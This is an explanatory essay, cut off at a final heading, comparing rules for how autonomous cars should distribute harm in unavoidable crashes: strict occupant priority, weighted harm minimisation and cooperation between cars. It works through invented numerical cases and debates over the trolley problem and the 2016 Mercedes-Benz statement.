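# How to program an autonomous car for an unavoidable crash: occupant priority, harm minimisation, bargaining, fault and incentives compared

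## The choice a car faces and five cases for testing a rule

An autonomous car is a road vehicle that software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Much of that software exists to prevent collisions, but it cannot prevent all of them. In an unavoidable crash, every manoeuvre left to the car carries a substantial risk of injuring someone, as when a truck drifts across the centre line or a child falls in the road a few metres ahead. The car can usually still brake or steer, which may change what it hits or how fast it hits it. Its response affects who gets hurt and how badly, so some rule in its software distributes the danger between the occupant (anyone riding in the car) and outsiders (anyone else in harm's way, whether on foot, on a cycle or in another vehicle). Philosophers, lawyers, economists and engineers have proposed rules that range from protecting the occupant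 whatever the harm to outsiders to letting the parties trade the risk between them.

### Why good cars will still crash

The argument that such situations will arise owes most to Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, noted that at 100 km/h a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight, and that nobody can predict what every nearby road user will do in that time. Hardware faults, software bugs, misread objects and bad predictions will also each cause some crashes. Even a car with perfect parts must share the road with people. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, described a car waiting at a red light, with queued vehicles on every side, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The truck will hit the car even if the car has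 complete information and reacts instantly. Crashes could still happen without human drivers, since animals, pedestrians and cyclists would remain. In the United States in 2000, vehicles had 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists.

Roboticists call a state an inevitable collision state if every possible future path from it ends in a collision with some obstacle. A planner can look ahead and avoid such states, but among unpredictable people it can only make them less likely. To guarantee avoiding them, a car would constantly have to dodge harmless behaviour. Goodall's example is the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash.

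Crashes have since happened, but so far they illustrate the general point better than the dilemma. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, lists about 20 minor crashes in 2015, a collision with a bus that a Google car caused in 2016, the death later that year of a man whose Tesla was in "autopilot" mode, and the death in 2018 of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona. The Tesla's sensors had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, so no rule for weighing one victim against another would have helped in that case.

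Handing control back to a person at the last second is unlikely to help. On one test track, a quarter of the people in semi-automated cars read while the car drove itself. American guidance for highway designers allows a driver travelling at 100 km/h 200 to 400 metres to take in an unusual situation and react, which Goodall converts to 7 to 14 seconds. Emergencies rarely last that long, so the software keeps control through the crash.

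The software carries out a choice that people made much earlier. Goodall illustrates this with a two-lane bridge on which an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for the car alone. It can meet the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus driver corrects course but otherwise causes a severe crash at the corner of the car. A human driver would improvise, but the car will apply logic that a programmer wrote months or years before. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) calls this "contingency-planning", and the people who do it have time to think.

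### The default is a rule too

Suppose a manufacturer tries to avoid the choice by shipping a car that brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane. The car has no explicit crash rule, but it still distributes danger in a regular way. If the obstacle is a pedestrian, the pedestrian bears nearly all the danger, because the occupant is belted inside a steel shell. If the obstacle is an oncoming truck, the same behaviour leaves the occupant in grave danger. Nyholm and Smids imagine a car with five passengers, a heavy truck heading straight for it, and an elderly man walking on the pavement to the right. If the car brakes in its lane, the five passengers will probably die and the man will live, even though nobody wrote that outcome into the software.

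Goodall proposed that when his rules conflict or give no answer, the car should "brake and evade". This advice is sensible but incomplete, because evading one person can mean steering towards another.

A defender of the default might say that a car that holds its lane merely allows harm, whereas a car that swerves does harm, and that doing harm is worse. *The New Trolley Problem* finds that whether this distinction applies to driverless cars depends on how one conceives of the car's behaviour, which kinds of driverless car come into use, and what everyone expects of them as a condition of being on the road. Lawlor (2022) asks why, if it is right to divert a runaway trolley from many people towards one, an automated car should not swerve in an apparently similar case. There may be an answer, but a manufacturer whose cars brake in lane needs to give it, just as anyone who proposes another rule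 needs to defend theirs.

### Where the question came from

In 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined an ambulance that had to be programmed in advance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if that meant running over pedestrians, or never to do so. Debate about actual cars began later. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) dates the first papers in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014, a few years after legal scholars began writing on the subject. When Goodall wrote, he knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. He adapted his bridge example from a 2012 *New Yorker* piece by Gary Marcus.

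On 11 June 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar published the tunnel problem, a version of the question that others took up, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*. You are riding in an autonomous car along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance a child runs out, trips and blocks the lane. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar was more interested in who should decide than in what they should decide. He thought the dilemma had no correct solution that a designer could apply to everybody, compared it to an end-of-life decision in medicine, and concluded that in many such cases the person in the car should choose.

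Roger Crisp replied on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that there may well be a right answer which nobody yet knows. He argued that, given this uncertainty, a driver minimises her chance of acting wrongly by hitting the wall, since people disagree about whether she may hit the child but few would call it wrong for her to hit the wall. The same would apply to the car's designers. One reader objected that this intuition depends on the driver choosing to sacrifice herself. That seems right, and it weakens the step from drivers to designers, because designers who set the car to hit the wall make that choice for the occupant.

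### A common form for the rules

For cases like the bridge, Goodall described what he called a primitive scoring function. For each path the car might take, the function multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability given that path, then adds up the products. The car takes the path with the best total. The hardest technical problem is estimating the probabilities, and the hardest moral one is putting death, injury and property damage on a single scale of severity.

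Most crash rules fit a version of this formula that keeps the people separate. Choose the manoeuvre *a* that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(a) × hᵢ(a)

Here *a* is one of the manoeuvres open to the car, and the sum runs over every person *i* whom the crash may hurt. The term pᵢ(a) is the probability that person *i* is injured if the car performs *a*, and hᵢ(a) is the severity of that injury. Their product is person *i*'s expected harm, and adding these products over the people counted gives the total expected harm. The weight wᵢ is the number by which the rule multiplies person *i*'s expected harm before adding it to the sum.

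The rules differ mainly in how they set the weights. Harm minimisation, the utilitarian rule, gives everyone a weight of 1. Biased priority gives one side, usually the occupant, a larger but finite weight. Fault-weighting lowers the weight of people responsible for creating the danger. Under incentive-weighting, the designer picks the weights that lead people to behave best once they know the rule. Coasian bargaining, named after the economist Ronald Coase, sets no weights beforehand. The parties or their agents trade the right not to bear a risk, and the amount each would pay to avoid the risk serves as their weight.

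The formula cannot express strict occupant priority, because no finite weight is large enough. Suppose the occupant has a weight of 1,000, and one manoeuvre adds 0.0001 to the occupant's risk of death while the other adds 0.90 to a child's. The weighted harm to the occupant is 0.1, less than 0.90, so the formula still protects the child. A weight of 10,000 would reverse that result, but the formula would protect the child again if the added risk to the occupant were small enough. A car that follows strict priority must therefore rank the manoeuvres by the occupant's expected harm alone and consider outsiders only to break ties.

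The formula also assigns weights only to people, not to manoeuvres, so it counts a death from swerving the same as a death from staying in lane. A designer who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would have to add a separate penalty for swerving.

### Five cases

The cases below are for comparing the rules on equal terms. The numbers are invented, and each is one person's probability of death. To keep the arithmetic simple, a death counts as 1 and lesser injuries count as 0, so expected harm is the expected number of deaths.

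| Case | Manoeuvre | Occupant | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. TUNNEL | Stay in lane | 0.01 | Child 0.90 |
| | Swerve into the wall | 0.60 | Child 0 |
| 2. GROUP | Stay in lane | 0.01 | Five pedestrians, 0.60 each |
| | Swerve | 0.60 | Pedestrians 0 |
| 3. TWO CARS | Car A holds course | 0.01 (in A) | 0.20 (in B) |
| | Car A takes the shoulder | 0.05 (in A) | 0 (in B) |
| 4. HELMETS | Hit the helmeted rider | 0 | Helmeted rider 0.30 |
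| | Hit the unhelmeted rider | 0 | Unhelmeted rider 0.50 |
| 5. RUNNERS | Stay in lane | 0 | Three reckless runners, 0.80 each |
| | Swerve onto the pavement | 0 | One person on the pavement, 0.80 |

TUNNEL is Millar's problem with certain death replaced by probabilities. GROUP replaces the child with five pedestrians and leaves the occupant's position unchanged, so any change in a rule's verdict is due to the change in outsiders. In TWO CARS, the autonomous car A and the other car, B, carry one person each, and a small extra risk to A's occupant would remove a much larger risk to B's. HELMETS comes from Goodall, who pointed out that a car built to minimise damage would aim for the motorcyclist wearing a helmet, who had taken more care. In RUNNERS, three people have run recklessly into the road, while a fourth has only been standing on the pavement. The occupant has nothing at stake in HELMETS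 or RUNNERS.

The formula turns each case into a comparison of two sums. In TUNNEL, staying in lane scores 0.90 times the child's weight plus 0.01 times the occupant's, and swerving scores 0.60 times the occupant's. The car stays in its lane if 0.90 times the child's weight is less than 0.59 times the occupant's. Everyone who accepts the numbers must agree on this condition, and the disagreement is about the weights. A real car would have to estimate the numbers from imperfect sensors and injury statistics.

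### Are cases like these any use?

All five cases resemble the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley but wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies and five live either way. Strictly speaking, the problem is to explain why the two judgements differ, but many writers use the name for the cases themselves. Writers have disagreed for a decade about whether such cases can help anyone decide how to program a car.

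Nyholm and Smids made the best-known sceptical argument. They found three differences between trolley cases and the real task of programming a car. One is how the decision is made. In a trolley case, one person reacts on the spot and may consider only a few facts, whereas carmakers, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and citizens can take months to decide how to program a car and may consider anything they think relevant. Another is responsibility. Trolley cases leave out who is to blame for the danger and who will answer for the deaths, but a society that allows these cars on its roads has to address both questions.

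The remaining difference is that the car faces uncertain outcomes. In the example of the truck and the elderly pedestrian, it does not know the truck's load, how slippery the road is, whether the truck driver will brake half a second before impact, or whether the old man will jump clear. Nyholm and Smids argue that reasoning about such risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Many people who would refuse to kill the pedestrian for certain might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him to save five passengers, and the standard trolley cases give no practice in such judgements.

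These differences are real, but not all of them count against asking how many people a rule would kill. Nyholm and Smids note that minimising expected deaths can look more reasonable as an aim for planners than as a standard for judging a driver's reaction in an emergency. The five cases above partly answer the complaint about certainty because they include risks, but they specify each risk exactly, which no sensor will do. Only RUNNERS explicitly involves responsibility.

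In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), Heather Roff, then at the Brookings Institution, raises a more technical objection, based on the mathematics she expects autonomous cars to use, the partially observed Markov decision process. In this model the car never observes the full state of its surroundings. It assigns probabilities to the states it might be in, takes an action, receives new observations and a reward signal, revises the probabilities and acts again. It learns a policy, a mapping from these probabilities to actions that brings the highest expected reward over time. The process does not include a single decision between two known outcomes. Training the car on trolley cases would not help either, because it would need hundreds or thousands of them, each marked with the right answer, and people cannot agree on the right answers. Roff concludes that the comparison with trolley problems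 is a red herring and that the ethical choices lie in the objectives and rewards that engineers set.

Roff's description rules out a car that pauses to deliberate, but it still requires someone to choose the weights. An engineer who sets the rewards must decide how heavily to penalise injuring the occupant and how heavily to penalise injuring a pedestrian, and the ratio between the two penalties is a weight in the formula's sense.

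The philosopher Geoff Keeling gave the fullest reply to the sceptics in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), which sorts their objections into four arguments. According to the "Not Going to Happen Argument", cars will never face such dilemmas. Johannes Himmelreich, who gives the most careful version, argues that a car slow enough to have a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car fast enough to face one is unlikely to have enough control to choose. Keeling thinks there are plausible counterexamples, including Goodall's bridge, but he grants the point for the sake of argument and denies that it matters. He argues that an idealised case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it makes a moral difference, just as the ideal gas law describes how real gases behave even though no gas is ideal.

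In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the people in the crowd. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, he will die and the crowd will be safe. A car that only minimised harm would have to ram him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and infers that something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. A committed utilitarian could reject that intuition but would have to say so openly, and it is fair to use a test case to bring this out.

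Keeling answers Nyholm and Smids's "Moral Difference Argument" by saying that a feature which matters in a simple case still matters when other features are present. On risk, he separates how likely each outcome is from how good or bad it would be. Trolley cases bear only on the second, but nobody can compute an expected value without it. This separation is convincing up to a point. It is harder to defend if exposing someone to a risk is itself a wrong, apart from any harm that follows, or if a 1 per cent risk of death is less than a hundredth as bad as certain death. Keeling's framework can include such values because it counts facts about what the car did among the outcomes, but cases in which everything is certain could not reveal them, which is a reason to include probabilities in the test cases.

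The "Impossible Deliberation Argument" holds that cars run on learned networks and so cannot follow rules derived from trolley cases. Keeling concedes that this argument is decisive against all of what he calls collision optimisation algorithms. These algorithms, which some philosophers have proposed, take a dilemma as input and return the permitted actions. Derek Leben's, for instance, compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action whose worst-off person has the best chance. Keeling's reasons are that a car will not know how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive, and that engineers do not build cars around such explicit rules. A moral theory can still play the more modest role of explaining what makes a manoeuvre right, without being the procedure the car uses to choose it, and that explanation can guide engineers in their many technical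 choices.

The last of the four, the "Wrong Question Argument", is also Himmelreich's. He argues that because people disagree about morality, society needs a compromise among its members rather than a philosopher's verdict. Keeling accepts that a crash rule needs broad public acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because a rule's immorality would be a reason against it even if a majority favoured it.

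The two sides have moved closer but still disagree. Nyholm now holds that the comparison is always useful, if only because listing the differences shows what the ethics of real crashes must address. Paulo (2023) goes further in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, drawing direct analogies from the classic trolley cases to certain crash dilemmas. But *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses doubt that any car will ever have to solve a trolley problem and treats the topic as useless for both ethical theory and programming.

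At the opposite extreme from that scepticism, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) treats every junction where a collision is imminent as some form of trolley problem. It proposes a software component that learns how to respond from human preferences, through the same kind of training that developers use to shape chatbots' behaviour. Because the component learns its behaviour, the part of Keeling's objection to collision algorithms that concerns explicit rules doesn't apply to it. Roff's objection still does, because the people who supply the preferences must already have a view about whom the car should hit, and training on their answers cannot show that the view is right.

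## Strict occupant priority

No finite weight can express strict occupant priority, so its definition has to be an ordering, in which outsiders matter only when two manoeuvres are equally safe for the occupant. Write O(a) for the occupant's expected harm if the car performs manoeuvre *a*, adding up the figures if several people are on board, and U(a) for the total expected harm to outsiders. The car prefers *a* to *b* if

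O(a) < O(b), or O(a) = O(b) and U(a) < U(b)

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way. The second letter of a word affects its position only among words with the same first letter.

Under strict occupant priority, even a tiny reduction in the occupant's risk takes precedence over any harm to others. Suppose that braking leaves the occupant with a 0.010 probability of death and endangers nobody else. Swerving lowers that probability to 0.009 but takes the car through a bus queue of 50 people, each of whom has a 0.90 probability of dying. A car programmed this way would swerve, causing 45 expected deaths to reduce the occupant's probability of death by 0.001. It would do the same if the queue held 50,000 people.

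Risk estimates are also almost never exactly equal, so the tie-break would rarely apply, and sensor noise in the third decimal place could decide who dies. An engineer might therefore treat two manoeuvres as tied if the occupant's risks differ by less than 0.01. Applied pair by pair, this rule can produce a cycle in which every manoeuvre loses to another. Suppose braking, steering left and steering right expose the occupant to risks of 0.010, 0.018 and 0.026, and outsiders to risks of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Steering left beats braking, and steering right beats steering left, because the occupant's risks count as tied in each pair and outsiders fare better. But braking beats steering right, because the occupant's risks differ by 0.016. The engineer can avoid the cycle by finding the occupant's lowest risk, keeping every manoeuvre within 0.01 of it, and choosing the one that is best for outsiders,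 which here is steering left. The size of the tolerance is then a moral choice, and a tolerance of 0.05 would reverse the verdict in TWO CARS.

### Verdicts on the five cases

| Case | Occupant's risk under each manoeuvre | Choice | Expected deaths among outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUNNEL | 0.01 or 0.60 | Stay in lane | 0.90 |
| GROUP | 0.01 or 0.60 | Stay in lane | 3.00 |
| TWO CARS | 0.01 or 0.05 | Hold course | 0.20 |
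| HELMETS | 0 or 0 | Tied | Depends on the tie-break |
| RUNNERS | 0 or 0 | Tied | Depends on the tie-break |

Replacing the child with five pedestrians more than triples the expected deaths outside the car but does not change what the car does. In HELMETS and RUNNERS the occupant has nothing at stake, so occupant priority does not decide between the manoeuvres. The tie-break in the definition would send the car into the helmeted rider in HELMETS and onto the pavement in RUNNERS, because those manoeuvres have the lower totals. A defender of occupant priority could adopt a different tie-break, such as never leaving the lane, without making the occupant less safe.

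*Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (Berkey 2020) describes two situations in which the rule causes more harm than in TUNNEL. In one, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers has strayed into an autonomous car's lane on a cliffside road. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, and the bus will then have a 90 per cent chance of going over the edge. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its single occupant has a 10 per cent risk of death. A car that follows the rule strictly keeps going, which results in about 28 expected deaths.

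In the other, a small car has stopped across the road in front of an autonomous sport utility vehicle (SUV). The SUV could hit a concrete wall, with a 2 per cent risk of death for its occupant, or cross the opposite lane to the far shoulder, where the occupant would suffer at worst a minor injury. Crossing would probably make an oncoming truck swerve into the stopped car and kill the two people inside. Berkey's figures imply about 1.26 expected deaths in that car. An SUV with strict occupant priority would cross. It would probably hit nothing, so a count of its own collisions would not include the deaths it caused.

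### The car as its user's agent

The agency argument is that someone who acts on your behalf should put your interests ahead of a stranger's. An autonomous car acts on behalf of its passenger, who normally wants to survive, so it should protect her first. *Why Self-Driving Cars Must NOT Be Programmed to Kill* also treats the car as a sort of agent, but proposes letting the consumer or occupant decide how to program it. That conclusion fits the premises better, because a passenger in TUNNEL might prefer hitting the wall to killing a child, and a car that always protected her first would then be a poor agent for her.

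The premise about agents also needs a limit, because an agent may do for someone only what that person could permissibly do for herself. A bodyguard may pull a client out of the line of fire but may not push a passer-by into it, whatever the terms of the contract. So the argument depends on whether the occupant may kill the child to save her own life, which cannot be settled by appeal to the agency relationship.

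It is also unclear whether a car is one person's agent. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, grants that an owner may expect her car to put her safety first, and that disappointing her could slow the adoption of a safer technology. But he notes that a maker may update all its cars together, using data that some of them recorded. The cars then form one system in many ways, so it is awkward to think of each as containing a separate agent.

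A related defence is that carmakers already protect their customers at other people's expense, most obviously by selling large SUVs, and few people accuse them of wrongdoing for it. Berkey replies that this practice is more troubling than it looks. People overlook the problem partly because most other products can be made safer for the buyer without endangering anyone else, and partly because a single firm that refused to sell SUVs would change little, since its customers would buy from a competitor. Even someone who accepts SUVs could object to strict priority, because a heavy body makes a crash worse for the other side but doesn't steer the car towards anyone, as strict priority can.

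### Refusing to be sacrificed

Most people believe that morality allows a person to refuse to give up her life for strangers, even several of them. Driving into the wall in TUNNEL would probably kill the occupant. She may therefore refuse to do it, and a car that acts in her place may be programmed not to do it either.

But the familiar examples of this permission involve letting people die. Someone who declines to jump in front of a train to stop it leaves others in a danger she did not create, whereas the occupant of a car that stays in its lane is sitting in the object that kills the child. Permission to let a stranger die does not automatically include permission to run the stranger over. Berkey adds that people who travel in vehicles impose serious risks on others, while pedestrians impose none merely by using the road. He finds it plausible that vehicle users should therefore bear a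 greater share of the danger. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen has also argued for directing risk towards the car's user.

The permission to put oneself first also depends on the size of the sacrifice. A person who may refuse to die for a stranger might also be allowed to refuse an extra 0.04 risk of death, as in TWO CARS. But it is hard to believe that she may refuse an extra 0.001 risk if 50 other people would die as a result. Strict priority requires the permission to hold however small the sacrifice is.

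Even where the occupant does have this permission, it may not pass to the people who write the software. She may refuse because the life at stake is her own. An engineer deciding how the car should behave in TUNNEL is not risking her own life, and the occupant and the child are both strangers to her. Similarly, a shipwrecked swimmer may be entitled to keep the only lifebelt for herself, but a lifeguard with one lifebelt to throw cannot cite that entitlement as a reason for throwing it to her when it could save five others.

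The occupant might transfer the permission by authorising the engineer to act for her. That would cover only people who had authorised the engineer, which excludes a child asleep in the back seat, and it would not permit the engineer to do anything the occupant could not. Alternatively, the maker might owe its customers special care, as a doctor does her patients. Such duties exist, but a contract between the maker and the buyer cannot reduce what either of them owes to a pedestrian who did not agree to it.

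An engineer has her own reason to hesitate before programming the car to hit the wall, because she would be choosing the sacrifice on someone else's behalf, as the reader who answered Roger Crisp noticed. But a car that stays in its lane would kill the child, who has not consented either. The engineer has to justify both options as a third party, and the occupant's personal permission does not settle the choice for her.

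### The control argument and the Mercedes-Benz statement

At the Paris motor show in October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, argued that a car should protect the people it is sure of saving, regardless of who they are. Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, reported that the company would program its future autonomous cars to save their occupants, and quoted von Hugo as saying, "Save the one in the car." Von Hugo explained that crashes are complicated, and that if the car sacrificed its occupants, nobody could know what would happen next to the people it had spared.

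The car can predict and control what happens to its occupant better than what happens to a stranger. A reliable rescue is worth more than an uncertain one, so the car should save its occupant. In *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, Morris (2016) found this rationale broadly compelling.

The premise about prediction is plausible, since the maker knows much more about its own seat belts and crumple zones than about how a pedestrian will move. But the calculation can already represent this uncertainty in its probabilities. In TUNNEL, swerving adds 0.59 to the occupant's risk and removes 0.90 from the child's. If the child might die anyway, perhaps because another car is following, swerving removes less risk, but it still reduces the expected number of deaths unless the child's remaining risk is above 0.31. In GROUP, each of the five pedestrians could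 have a remaining risk of up to 0.48 before staying in lane became the better choice. The control argument is therefore a good reason to discount doubtful rescues, but not to ignore those likely to succeed.

Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, object that the argument uses an imbalance in the car's data to justify favouring passengers. Data about passengers is easier to collect, so they worry that a maker could keep improving passengers' protection while neglecting everyone else's. The maker could then continue to use its poor data about people outside the car to excuse the priority.

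The statement drew wide attention, and in a 20 October update to his article, Morris reported that Mercedes-Benz insisted von Hugo had been misquoted. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the full statement from Daimler, the parent company. Daimler said that neither programmers nor software have the right to weigh one human life against another, and that it had made no decision in favour of vehicle occupants. It added that deciding for one person and against another is illegal in Germany, and that its engineers were working to avoid such dilemmas altogether. The magazine *Car and Driver*, which had also run the interview, told Jalopnik that nobody had yet notified it of any error.

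Von Hugo's remarks, even as first published, do not amount to strict priority. His advice applied when "all you know for sure" is that one death can be prevented, and a car that estimates a 0.90 risk to a child is not in that position. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) turns the quotation into a formal policy that counts the occupants an action is guaranteed to kill, excluding deaths that were unavoidable. Read literally, this policy would not forbid the swerve in TUNNEL, because a 0.60 risk is not a guarantee. Daimler's correction also leaves a gap, because the default behaviour of a car that does not weigh lives still determines how danger is distributed.

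### Why strict cars endanger one another

Buyers may be reluctant to ride in a car that could sacrifice them, but if everyone buys a car that strictly prioritises its occupants, other people's cars will put them at risk. In TWO CARS, suppose that every driver is equally likely to be in car A, which makes the choice, or in car B, which is affected by it. A driver's risk depends on her own car's rule when she is in A and on the other car's rule when she is in B.

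If all cars are strict, A holds course, and the driver faces a risk of 0.01 half the time and 0.20 the other half, an average of 0.105 per encounter. If all cars minimise harm, A takes the shoulder, and the driver's risks are 0.05 and 0, an average of 0.025. A lone strict driver among minimisers faces the lower risk from each case, 0.01 and 0, an average of 0.005. A lone minimiser among strict cars faces 0.05 and 0.20, an average of 0.125.

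| One driver's risk of death per encounter | All other cars are strict | All other cars minimise harm |
|---|---|---|
| Her car is strict | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Her car minimises harm | 0.125 | 0.025 |

A driver who chooses a strict car lowers her own risk by 0.02, whatever the other cars do, but raises the risk of the person she meets by 0.10. If every driver chooses one, each driver's risk is more than four times what it would be if nobody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* uses the same game to model decisions about unavoidable crashes.

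Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Todd Karhu* (2019), which announced a talk based on Karhu's joint work with Tomi Francis, predicts that cars which favour their occupants will soon dominate an unregulated market. It also raises the possibility that every passenger would be safer if such cars were banned. Berkey argues that no firm is permitted to be the first to sell cars that systematically prioritise their occupants, but that once one firm has done so, the others are probably permitted to follow.

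The argument assumes that drivers are sometimes in car A and sometimes in the other car. With these numbers, a driver who expected to be in car A more than five-sixths of the time would be safer if all cars were strict. Someone riding in an autonomous car among human-driven ones may be in that position, because her car's software makes the choice and the other driver has no such rule. Berkey expects early owners of autonomous cars to be richer than average, so strict priority would move danger from wealthier people to poorer ones. He would give users of autonomous cars some priority if everyone could afford one, since people who drove themselves would then be choosing to impose extra risk. Until then, he wants programmers to spread road risks as equally as they can without increasing the total harm. He thinks minimising harm would come close to this, because people can rarely predict which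 side of a conflict they will be on.

### Could the cars cooperate without a regulator?

One commenter in the online discussion *[LINK] Utilitarian self-driving cars?* suggested that cars should protect their own occupants but use a "superrational" decision theory, so that they would not defect against each other. The commenter suspected that, in sufficiently symmetric situations, this would amount to minimising harm to everybody.

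Conitzer considers two cars of the same make that pass each other and can each drive aggressively or defensively. Under causal decision theory, which most economists accept, a car's choice depends only on what its action will cause. Its action cannot affect the other car's, so it drives aggressively. Under evidential decision theory, the car's choice also counts as evidence of the other's. The other car runs the same algorithm and so will make the same choice, and both are better off driving defensively. Functional decision theory also favours driving defensively, because the two choices are logically linked. Under this theory, an agent generally acts as it would have committed itself to act beforehand. Conitzer sees some merit in this reasoning but does not endorse the theory, because it would also require an agent to carry out a disastrous threat after the threat had failed.

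TWO CARS is harder than Conitzer's example because only one of the cars has a choice. When car A's software acts, it already has the information that it is in A. Its occupant's risk is 0.01 if it holds course and 0.05 if it takes the shoulder, and an identical program in car B does not change either figure. Evidential reasoning at that point therefore still favours holding course. A self-interested driver has reason to cooperate only if someone sets the rule before anyone knows who will be in which car. Conitzer observes that an algorithm's designer can make such a commitment under any of these theories.

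A large maker might choose harm minimisation out of self-interest. If its whole fleet minimised harm, each customer's risk per encounter would rise by 0.02 because of her own car's behaviour and fall by 0.10 multiplied by the maker's share of cars on the road. A maker with more than a fifth of the cars would therefore make its own customers safer on balance. It could protect them even better by having its cars spare only others of the same make, which would help its customers at any market share. A second commenter in the same discussion expected makers to adopt this policy, with cars that first avoid collisions with their own make and then protect their occupants, regardless of the other vehicle. Drivers of rare makes and human drivers would then still face the full risk of 0.20.

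If a fleet makes decisions jointly, buyers might also lose the occupant priority they were promised. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* points out that Mercedes vehicles acting together might sacrifice a passenger in one car to save two in another.

Cars of different makes could cooperate only if each had reliable information about the other's rule. Game theorists have studied this as a contest between programs that can read each other's code. The simplest cooperative program, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces to work in the 1980s, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In TWO CARS, a car running it would take the shoulder only for a car with the same program. If every car ran it, each driver's risk would be 0.025. A driver who switched to a strict car would raise hers to 0.105 because the others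 would stop sparing her, so nobody would gain by switching. But a software update to one car would end the cooperation, and researchers have looked for more tolerant versions.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that cars would not need to read each other's code in full, because a single number measuring how similar two programs are can support the same cooperative outcomes. Mutual defection is also stable, and learning programs that started from random settings generally ended up defecting. Programs first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) finds several stable outcomes for a library of twelve programs, even when each can read the other completely. In some, both players always cooperate, and in another they do so with a probability of only 11/18.

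Cooperation without a regulator is therefore possible in principle, but visible code does not guarantee it. Somebody would also have to certify that each car ran its announced program, and a body that every maker trusted to do this would be doing part of a regulator's job. The arrangement would protect only people in cars that took part. A pedestrian has no program to show, so in TUNNEL and GROUP these cars would still stay in their lanes.

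## Biased priority: counting everyone, but not equally

A car can favour its occupant without ignoring everyone else. Under biased priority, each outsider has a weight of 1 and the occupant has a finite weight *k*. The car performs the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

k × O(a) + U(a)

where O(a) is again the occupant's expected harm and U(a) the outsiders' total. If k is 1, this is harm minimisation. A higher k favours the occupant, and a lower one favours outsiders.

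A finite weight limits the harm favouritism can do. If k is at least 1, the car never picks a manoeuvre whose total expected harm is more than k times the lowest total available, because weighting the occupant can multiply a total by at most k. Strict priority has no such limit. In the bus-queue example, the strict car causes about 4,500 times the harm that braking would have caused. A biased car would swerve into that queue only if k were above 45,000.

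### Break-even weights

The break-even weight is the harm that a manoeuvre would spare outsiders divided by the harm it would add for the occupant. A car protects its occupant if its k is higher than this weight and protects the outsiders if its k is lower.

| Case | Harm spared to outsiders | Harm added for the occupant | Break-even weight | Car with k = 2 | Car with k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
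| TUNNEL | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.53 | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| GROUP | 3.00 | 0.59 | 5.1 | Swerves | Stays in lane |
| TWO CARS | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5 | Takes the shoulder | Holds course |

In HELMETS and RUNNERS, k makes no difference, and the car does what a strict car with the standard tie-break would do. An article in Zócalo Public Square adds another option to HELMETS: hitting the truck ahead and injuring the car's own occupant. If hitting the truck carried a 0.10 risk of death for the occupant and none for anyone else, the break-even weight against hitting the helmeted rider would be 3. A car with k = 2 would hit the truck, and one with k = 6 would hit the rider.

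A car with k = 6 behaves like a strict car in TUNNEL, GROUP and TWO CARS. A sixth pedestrian in GROUP would raise the break-even weight to 6.1, and the car would then swerve. It would also hit the cliff wall to save the bus in Berkey's cliffside case, where the break-even weight is nearly 280. A bias changes what the car does only when the break-even weight lies between 1 and k.

A car that protects its occupants isn't necessarily biased. With four people on board in TUNNEL, each facing the same risks, the break-even weight falls to 0.38, so even a car that weights everyone equally stays in its lane.

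### A limited right to favour oneself

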